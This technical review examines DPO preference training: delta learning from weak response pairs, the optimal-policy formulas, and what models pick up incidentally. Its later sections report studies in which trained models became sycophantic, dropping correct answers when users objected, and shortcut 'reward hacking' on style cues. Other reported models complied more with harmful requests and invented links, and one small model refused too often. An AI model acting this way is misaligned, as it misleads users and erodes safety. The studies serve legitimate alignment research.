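The two studies also used different data. Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses in a dataset from a single model and used about six times as many prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mixed responses from many sources and sorted them with a reward model, so responses at different quality levels may also differ in style. A consistent difference between two models from the same family may be easier to learn from than a difference of the same size between unrelated responses, though no experiment has tested this directly.

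For a developer who can choose the data, higher-quality chosen responses are probably worth having, provided the rejected ones remain clearly worse. The evidence is weaker for a developer who has only old data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* defines its five quality levels relative to each other, so they don't show which responses were weaker than Tülu's own. The clearest tests of weaker responses are the filtered UltraFeedback pairs, which added 0.6 and 1.2 points; the Qwen 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs, which added 2.1 points; and the s1 pairs in mathematics.

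In these tests the policy was at most moderately ahead. Qwen 1.5B trailed Tülu by 11.4 points, and that gap was already enough to reduce the gain. A current model is much further ahead of responses written in 2022 or 2023. All the policies tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, except the 32B version of Olmo 3. The results make it reasonable to try old preference pairs on a much stronger model, but they don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

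## Why can a difference between weak responses teach a stronger model?

SFT trains a model to write like its examples, so weak examples make a strong model worse. DPO instead trains the model on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, and applies that difference to what the model already writes. Whether this improves the model depends on where both responses come from.

### The best policy for pairs from two sources

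Suppose one source writes all the chosen responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones, as when Geng and colleagues paired two models of different sizes. Let $\pi_c(y)$ and $\pi_r(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources write response $y$ to a given prompt. No judge compares the responses, so the labels record only which source wrote each response.

Now take two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and hide the labels. Either the chosen source wrote $y_1$ and the rejected source $y_2$, which has probability $\pi_c(y_1)\pi_r(y_2)$, or the reverse, which has probability $\pi_c(y_2)\pi_r(y_1)$. The probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is therefore

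$$\frac{\pi_c(y_1)\,\pi_r(y_2)}{\pi_c(y_1)\,\pi_r(y_2) + \pi_c(y_2)\,\pi_r(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(y_1)}{\pi_r(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(y_2)}{\pi_r(y_2)}\right)$$

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Differential Information* that this is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ as the reward. A response gets a high reward if it is more typical of the chosen source than of the rejected one, whether or not it is good.

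The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict the labels with the correct probabilities. For this, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has to equal $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ up to a constant. Solving for the policy gives the formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SFT on the chosen responses has a simpler optimum, $\pi_c$. This optimum doesn't depend on the reference model, so with enough training the model loses whatever advantage it started with.

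Won and colleagues also compared two losses on real preference data, training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro. Models trained with the DPO loss got higher scores from a reward model than those trained with the same loss without the reference model. This fits the idea that preference pairs describe a change to make to the model, not a finished policy to copy.

The formula doesn't limit the change to quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to predict the transfer of an unwanted trait.

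### Good, mediocre and bad answers

Suppose every answer is good, mediocre or bad, and the model already gives good answers more often than either source.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chosen source | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rejected source | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Optimum for SFT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
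| Optimum for DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the model's probabilities by the ratios gives 1.75, 0.25 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum gives the DPO optimum. Good answers rise from 70% to 87% of the model's responses, although the chosen source gives them only half the time.

In 16% of these pairs, the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one. These mistakes do no harm because the ratios already reflect them. This helps explain how Geng's datasets could work without a judge.

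The sources can be much weaker than this. If the chosen source gives 10% good, 20% mediocre and 70% bad answers, and the rejected source gives 4%, 16% and 80%, the DPO optimum still gives good answers 83% of the time.

However, a chosen source that is better on average can still teach the model to give fewer good answers. Suppose the chosen source's answers are 20% good, 75% mediocre and 5% bad, while the rejected source's are 30% good, 20% mediocre and 50% bad. With 2 points for a good answer and 1 for a mediocre one, the chosen source averages 1.15 and the rejected source 0.80. Yet good answers are more common among the rejected responses, so DPO lowers the model's share of good answers from 70% to 33%. DPO helps reliably only if the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency rises with quality, including at the model's current level.

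In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether such a ratio tracks quality. For 221 pairs of models from the Llama and Mistral families, they used the log-ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker one's to pick the better of two responses. The responses came from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs whose ranking people have verified. Accuracy rose with the gap in ability between the two models and was close to chance (50%) when they were almost equally able.

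The ratio can therefore rank text that neither model generated. It is less certain whether the ratio can still rank responses that are far better than either model's own, which is the case that matters for a strong policy.

A larger model from the same family is not always a suitable source of preferred responses. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses from the 7B ZeroSearch model over those from the 3B one lowered its F1 score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two ZeroSearch models had learned different things because they were trained on tasks of different difficulty. If so, they would differ in more than quality.

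The paper also checked its size-based labels against known correct answers. Exact matching could separate only 18% to 24% of the pairs, mostly because both responses were wrong. Among the pairs it could separate, the labels were right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agent tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

### When the rejected responses are the model's own

A developer with old human-written answers but no rejected responses might pair each answer with the model's own output and always prefer the human one. The rejected source is then the reference model, so with $\beta = 1$ the optimum is the chosen source, just as with SFT. If the human answers are like the chosen source in the table above, good answers fall from 70% to 50%. A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse:

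| $\beta$ | Weaker source rejected: good | Bad | Own outputs rejected: good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

Bad answers are four times as common among the human answers as among the model's own. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula squares this ratio and makes bad answers 16 times as likely before normalization, so the trained model gives more bad answers than the people did. A small $\beta$ produces a large improvement when the rejected responses come from a weaker source, but it is harmful here.

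Continually sampling new rejected responses from the policy as it changes prevents this overshoot. As the policy moves towards the human answers, the difference between chosen and rejected responses shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, the process settles where 52% of answers are good, close to the human 50%. This is why DPO behaved almost like SFT in the analysis of fresh rejected responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*.

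Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses this pull towards the chosen source deliberately. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, take the responses in an SFT dataset as chosen and the model's own as rejected, and train with a loss of the same form as DPO. They then repeat the process, using the trained model as the new reference model and the new source of rejected responses. With $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, they prove that the best policy after round $t$ is

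$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Once the model produces each response as often as it appears in the data, the ratio is 1 for every response and further rounds change nothing. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training can settle only at this point. In the three-answer example with $\lambda = 2$, the share of good answers goes from 70% to 61% and then 56%, approaching 50%. With $\lambda$ below 0.5, each round would overshoot by more than the last. Chen, Deng and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the model nears the data.

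In the SPIN experiments, this pull was upwards. The model was a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on the dataset, and the target responses, which the theory treats as human, came from a stronger OpenAI model. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains approached zero. More SFT on the same data added less than one point. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target responses puts a ceiling on the model. The same formula pulls a model that starts above that ceiling down to it.

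The model's own outputs are much more useful as chosen responses. If the model in the example learns to prefer them to those of the weaker rejected source, the optimum for $\beta = 1$ has 92% good answers. Won and colleagues work out which rejected source would lead DPO to any desired policy $\pi^*$ in this case:

$$\pi_r(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

The ideal rejected source gives too much probability to exactly the responses that the model should write less often. In a synthetic test with a known target policy $\pi^*$, DPO came closer to $\pi^*$ than four other preference losses did. A developer can't use the formula directly because it requires knowing $\pi^*$, which is the policy that training is meant to find.

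### The delta learning theorem

The formula compares probabilities for responses in the data, but delta learning also has to improve answers that the data doesn't contain. Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in a much simpler model, binary logistic regression. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is yes if their sum, weighted by a vector $\theta^*$, is positive. The model to be improved, called the student, has weights $\theta_0$, and two teachers have weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$.

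A model's accuracy depends only on the direction of its weights. A model whose weights point in exactly the correct direction is always correct, and one whose weights are at a right angle to that direction is correct half the time. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36°, 70% to 54° and 60% to 72°.

Both teachers answer each input. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the other's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, each update moves the student's weights in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' weights, each scaled to length 1.

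Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct weights and the weights of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher, respectively. The update's component in the correct direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are much worse than the student.

The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three weight vectors, each scaled to length 1, that are at right angles to $\theta^*$. Training improves the student at first if

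$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r) \;>\; 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The second measures how much the update reinforces the student's existing errors.

With many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the teachers' errors will rarely line up with the student's and the second term will usually be small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues show that more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help. This bound is conservative, and a direct calculation shows that about 65 dimensions are enough. With only three dimensions, about 60% of pairs would help.

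Training also has to stop early enough. The useful part of the update improves the student in proportion to the distance travelled. Errors at right angles to the student's own do little harm at first, but the harm grows with the square of the distance and eventually outweighs the gain. The full theorem sets a stopping point before that happens. It also shows that with large enough batches and a small enough learning rate, the randomness of real training is unlikely to undo the improvement.

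In practice, nobody can calculate the stopping point because it depends on the correct weights. In their language-model experiments, Geng and colleagues chose the amount of data by trial and error and found that a subset usually worked slightly better than all 264,806 pairs.

### Why shared errors may matter

The theorem shows that delta learning can work, but it may guarantee only a very small improvement. The table continues the example with a student at 80% and teachers at 70% and 60%. Its figures assume that there are enough dimensions for unrelated errors to be at right angles to one another, and that the updates are exact averages.

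| Training | Best accuracy along the way | After unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the 70% teacher | 81.8% | 70% |
| Prefer the 70% teacher to the 60% one, unrelated errors | 80.2% | 57% |
| Prefer the 70% teacher to the 60% one, same direction of error | 87.4% | 85% |

When the models' errors are unrelated, delta learning adds at most 0.2 percentage points, and unlimited training leaves the student worse than both teachers. Imitation does better if it stops early, because the student and the teacher make different mistakes that partly cancel. A gap in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain why DPO on weak data improved Llama when SFT on the same data made it worse.

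The last row suggests a better explanation. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of the error and leaves mostly useful signal. The student can then improve a great deal and remain better than both teachers. Imitation uses only one teacher, so nothing cancels the errors and the student copies them. Imitation does the most harm when the teacher shares the student's errors, because training then reinforces them.

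Two models from the same family probably share many errors, since they learned from similar data. This may be one reason Geng's pairs worked well. Xu, Xu and colleagues also recommend taking both models from one family, to limit differences that have nothing to do with quality. But no experiment here has measured how much two language models' errors overlap, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

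### How well do the assumptions hold?

The formula for DPO requires shared support, meaning that both sources give every response some probability. Otherwise, the ratio of their probabilities can be zero, infinite or undefined. Language models meet this condition in theory, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Won and colleagues also assume enough data to cover all possible responses, which no real dataset provides. In Geng's test with two Llama models, the data included only each model's most likely answer to each prompt. The data for one prompt then can't show how the ratio varies with quality, so the model being trained has to learn this from patterns across prompts.

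The problem is greatest for excellent answers that only the strong model can write. Neither source of training responses produces them, so the loss doesn't depend on their probabilities. Any improvement on these answers has to come from what the model learns about other responses.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the exact formula holds for a tabular policy, which can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some reward functions and may miss the optimum even with perfect data. But the same limit makes delta learning possible, because the model can't change the probabilities of the responses in the data without changing those of other responses. A tabular policy would learn nothing about which unseen responses are better.

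**Independent sampling.** The two-source formula doesn't apply if a judge chooses the preferred response after seeing both, as in UltraFeedback. In the three-answer example, a perfect judge would always prefer good answers to mediocre ones and mediocre ones to bad ones. No finite reward would fit such data exactly, and the optimum would give only good answers, whichever sources wrote them.

When human answers are paired with the model's own, a rule that always prefers the human answer trains the model to avoid its own answer even when that answer is better. A competent judge also prevents this by marking the better answer as the chosen response. Post-edits break the assumption of independence in another way, because they reuse much of the old system's text.

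The formula describes fully optimized training, but real training stops far from the optimum. Geng and colleagues used values of 5 and 10 for $\beta$, but their version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For a 700-token response, these values correspond to about 0.007 and 0.014 in the ordinary loss. The formula would then raise the ratio to a power between 70 and 140, which would exaggerate even tiny differences between the sources and leave the model with almost no variety. One pass through the data at a low learning rate changes the model much less, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where it ends.

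The theorem covers logistic regression, a linear model with one correct direction and two possible answers. A language model, by contrast, can improve at mathematics while getting worse at following instructions. The theorem's loss is also simpler than DPO's. It has no reference model, and its updates don't weaken as the gap between the two answers grows, so stopping early matters more.

The theorem's predictions only partly match the language-model experiments. It predicts that gains grow with the quality delta. Geng and colleagues found this for small deltas, but the gains levelled off at larger ones. The theorem also implies that almost any pair of teachers with a clear gap in quality should help when there are many dimensions. Language models have billions of parameters, yet preferring Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 32B or 14B version made Tülu worse, and the ZeroSearch pair made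 Qwen3-8B worse on MuSiQue. The theorem assumes teachers that are random apart from their accuracy, whereas real models differ from each other in much more systematic ways.

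## What else does the model learn from the difference?

The model learns any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, whether or not it is related to quality. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of whole responses, so it can't separate the reason for a preference from other features that accompany it. If the chosen responses are more accurate and also use more bullet points, the loss falls when the model becomes more accurate and also when it uses more bullet points.

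The incidental difference can have the larger effect, because the best policy scales up whatever is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose 70% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones are correct, while 90% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones use bullet points. Before training, the model is correct 80% of the time and uses bullet points 30% of the time. If the two features are unrelated and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is correct 90% of the time and uses bullet points 94% of the time.

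### How style comes to predict the label

This problem is worst when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in delta learning. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature then predicts the label. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that have the feature, with $p_c$ the larger. Guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both responses have it or neither does. If the models write independently, the guess is right with probability

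$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

In the example above, bullet points predict the label 85% of the time and correctness only 60% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the gap comes from the two models and not from chance.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its conversational ones, and the rejected model does the opposite. Bullet points then don't predict the label overall, but they predict it 90% of the time within each domain, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from conversation.

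Drawing the responses from a pool of models weakens the pattern, because the model that uses more bullet points will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. But features that generally go along with quality will still predict the label. Length will, for example, if better models tend to write longer answers.

Real pairs have such patterns. Qwen 3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen 3 0.6B 82% of the time, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer response than Gemma 2 9B 87% of the time. Responses from pairs of OLMo 2 models barely differed in length but did differ in formatting. On school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the notation around the final answer. The classifier scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and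 100% for another.

### What single pairs cost in performance

To measure the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset of OLMo-2-1B-SFT, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge model ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. OLMo-2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75 on four benchmarks before preference training.

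| Preference data | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 |

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained more from the original data than from the pairs in which Qwen 3 4B's response is preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's. Training on those pairs made three of the six models worse.

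Most of the chosen responses here were no weaker than the student's own. In the three pairs that lowered the score, even the rejected responses came from models that were better than the student at school mathematics. On GSM8K, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct scored 67.5 and Gemma 2 9B scored 79.5, while the student scored 51.9. Geng and colleagues had already found that pairs can do harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, so style may not be the only cause of the losses. The experiment gives good reason to be careful with single pairs, but it provides little evidence about old, weak data.

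Curci and colleagues call the problem reward hacking, because models learned to rank the single-pair data far more accurately than the original data without improving as much on benchmarks. They responded by trying more generators. They had nine models write the responses, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, and always treated a response from a higher tier as preferred over one from a lower tier. They did not run the direct test, which would have been to remove the style differences and retrain.

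| Student | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three students, this closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the original data. Most of the gain came from IFEval, and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat got worse at mathematics and programming. The nine models also included different and often weaker sources of rejected responses, so variety may not explain all of the gain. When the researchers instead mixed seven of the eight models already used in their single-pair experiments, the improvement over single pairs was smaller for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it and absent for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat.

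These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment in which one pair of Qwen models improved Tülu as much as its original judged data did. The two teams trained different students on different prompts, and nobody has yet found out which difference matters.

### A student more sycophantic than its teachers

A model can also pick up behavior that few benchmarks measure. In August 2026, Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from asking whether the model was sure to insisting that it was wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

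For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed at about that level through reinforcement learning. About half of the preference data was delta learning pairs, from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, and half was judged pairs. Training on the judged pairs alone gave 21%. Training on the delta learning pairs alone gave 35% according to the paper's main text and 38.1% according to its detailed results. Reversing the labels of those pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%, but it isn't a remedy because the model's accuracy on the full question set also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often reached the test's length limit before giving an answer.

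The researchers then trained 15 more copies of the student on the same prompts with responses from other pairs of models. The student started at 12.5%. The table shows some of the results.

| Chosen model | Its rate | Rejected model | Its rate | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 13.6% | Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 13.6% | Qwen 3 14B | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 22.2% |
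| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.3% | Qwen 3 4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |

The student's sycophancy depended on the rejected model as well as the chosen one. Qwen 3 32B gave in much less often than Llama 3.1 8B, but it produced the more sycophantic student when used as the chosen model, because the rejected model paired with it hardly ever gave in. That student was also nearly three times as sycophantic as Qwen 3 32B itself, the same kind of overshoot as in the experiment with section headers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the students.

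Model size is a possible confounder, since larger models were often more sycophantic and usually wrote the chosen responses. In the OLMo 2 pairs, however, the smaller model gave in more often, and preferring it made the student more sycophantic, which fits the ratio and not size. But in the last row of the table, Qwen 3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen 3 4B, and preferring it still doubled the student's rate. Perhaps the models' rates on this test capture only part of the difference that the student learned.

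In the main experiment, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B, which scored 79% on the full set of questions, while the student scored 56%. Two other pairs are closer to the case of weak preferred responses. Their chosen responses came from OLMo 2 7B, which also scored 56%, and Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 58%. Preferring these responses raised the student's rate by 5 and 9 points respectively, so the transfer doesn't require a much stronger teacher. No pair had a chosen model well below the student and a rejected model that was weaker still.

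SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset raised the rate to 21%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other preference losses raised it to between 32% and 45%. Two of the six were versions of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored objective, so changing how the loss treats absolute probabilities did not prevent the transfer.

The source of the pairs mattered more. Tülu-3-8B's original preference data came from many models and a judge, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

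How far this extends beyond the test is uncertain. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, Olmo gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so there was little room for an increase. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applied DPO to Llama models, mostly with the same dataset, and found almost no overall change in sycophancy. However, it found that the trained model praised users for pseudo-profound questions about physics, which it had answered neutrally before training. The two results may differ because of the models or because flattery and giving in to an objection are different behaviors.

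### Looking for the responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues could not find any pairs that taught sycophancy, so they could not remove it by deleting those pairs. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with several turns, and only 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked and the chosen one was simply better. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses. When exactly one response accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would expect training on it to make the model less sycophantic.

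They then used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each pair, they took the difference between the average activations for the chosen and rejected responses and compared it with the change in activations that went along with sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that matched most closely didn't reduce the rate. The amount of data mattered more than which pairs it contained. Training on 10,000 random delta learning pairs gave a rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27% and 100,000 gave 33%. This is consistent with thousands of pairs each contributing a little.

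Pairs that look ordinary can carry other traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores each preference pair by how much an instruction, such as one to be extremely sycophantic, raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO on the highest-scoring pairs strengthens the trait, even when the student is not the model that scored them. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect on an older, more varied dataset. With the delta learning pairs, training on the top 25,000 made the student at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000, which again suggests that the signal is spread throughout the dataset.

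Filtering also often fails for SFT data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop an Olmo model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words, but removing 10% of all documents, chosen by several methods, made no difference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that filtering out a hidden liking for an animal worked well when the animal was a dog and less well when it was an elephant.

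It works much better when the data contains clear examples of the behavior. OLMo-2-7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used the same activation method to rank the 378,000 training pairs. In many of the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the behavior by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing every pair that involved any of four of the 20 source models cut it by 84%. The strength of those four models relative to OLMo is unknown, but the labels caused the problem here, and better responses with the same labels would not have helped.

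A developer who writes new pairs can check for confounders earlier. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) compares how much two responses differ on the intended criterion with how much they differ in overall quality, and keeps pairs in which the criterion explains most of the difference. With equal amounts of data, these pairs worked better than pairs in which other differences dominated. The method requires someone to specify the criterion, so it might not have caught sycophancy in pairs meant to teach general quality.

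### Safety when different models write the two responses

Safety training is especially sensitive to shortcuts, because a model can learn the style of a safe answer without learning when to refuse. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the preference pairs. They then used 100 prompts to try to get harmful answers from each model. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the six models.

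| Chosen response | Rejected response | Labels set by | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response in the old dataset | Student's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model | Student's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o | Student's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar models | Worst of the six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Old dataset's original pairs | Old dataset's original pairs | People | 26% | 4–41% |
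| Best of 11 models | Worst of the 11 | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's own best | Student's own worst | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

The top row most closely matches the problem of outdated data. Developers take human-preferred responses from an existing dataset and always rank them above the new model's own answers. This gave the worst average result. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether those old responses were weaker than the student's, and the chosen responses from GPT-4o and the larger models were probably stronger. All three sources of chosen responses led to about equally bad results, so the quality of the chosen response can't explain much of the difference.

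Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial cues. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. They tried to find the cue in the pairs from the old dataset. Matching the average length of the two responses lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. The rate was 53% after matching their relevance to the prompt and 60% after removing stray formatting.

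The labelling rule is another possible explanation. In the top three rows, the student's own answer is always labelled as the worse one, even when it is a good refusal. The largest drop in the table, from over 50% to under 30%, occurs when a reward model or a person sets the labels instead. The remaining difference between the student's own responses and the 11-model pool is smaller and depends on the measure. The rates above are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether answers were harmful. By a cruder measure, which looks for typical refusal phrases, the 11-model pool did at least as well as the student's own responses for all six students.

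These effects did not show up in general benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues used the different sources on general prompts, the same student's average scores typically differed by no more than two points.

In the experiment where Llama and Gemma refused less after training on their own outputs, most pairs contained two refusals, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. Wang's student models had only just gone through SFT, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers, which probably gave a clearer contrast. A developer can't assume that pairs from a single model are safe without checking how many contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

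Always preferring somebody else's refusal can also cause the opposite problem. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose developers first paired human-written refusals with the model's own answers. The model began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. The developers attributed this to the human refusals being text that the model was very unlikely to write. When they instead instructed the model to write its own refusals and used those as the chosen responses, neither problem appeared. They don't say whether the human refusals were better or worse than the model's.

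Even careful judging doesn't guarantee safety. Goodfire found that DPO on either Olmo 3's or Tülu 3's preference data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although their general scores improved. The trained models also gave many more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built both datasets, says Goodfire traced part of the safety loss to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance. Such pairs often presented the request as fiction, and a judge that rewards following instructions may well score the story above the refusal.

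### Combining several weak pairs

If each pair of models teaches a different mix of useful and incidental differences, combining several pairs might keep more of the useful ones. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tests this with Preference Delta Aggregation. Unlike most of the studies above, it takes preferred responses only from models that scored below the student, Qwen3-8B, on the tasks in question.

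Pairs from different models taught the student different habits. On 500 MuSiQue questions, which require several searches, the untrained student checked its information 57% of the time and adapted its search to what it had found 24% of the time. After training on pairs from the search agents Search-R1 7B and 3B, it adapted its search 89% of the time but checked its information only 5% of the time. Training on pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 1.7B had the opposite effect, lowering adapting to 15% and raising checking to 76%. Both trained students scored higher on MuSiQue than the untrained one, so the score alone would not have shown that each used one of these useful habits less often.

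The ZeroSearch pair lowered the student's score, and a pair from SSRL, another method for training search agents, failed similarly. DPO on the search data also lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, so the researchers switched to ORPO, a preference loss that includes an SFT term.

Preference Delta Aggregation trains a separate LoRA adapter on each pair of models. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction $\Delta W$ to each selected weight matrix. The method splits each correction into three factors:

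$$\Delta W_i = U_i S_i V_i^\top$$

The columns of $U_i$ and $V_i$ are the directions in which the correction acts, and $S_i$ holds their strengths. Separately trained adapters can represent similar directions in different coordinates, so averaging the factors directly may cancel useful changes. The method therefore rotates each adapter's factors, without changing its correction, to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible. It then averages each factor across the adapters and multiplies the averages to get a single adapter.

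The table compares this with simpler ways to combine the same data, using three pairs of models for reasoning and four for search.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| One pair, average | 75.1 | 52.4 |
| One pair, best | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
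| Separate adapters, aligned first | 79.3 | 58.0 |

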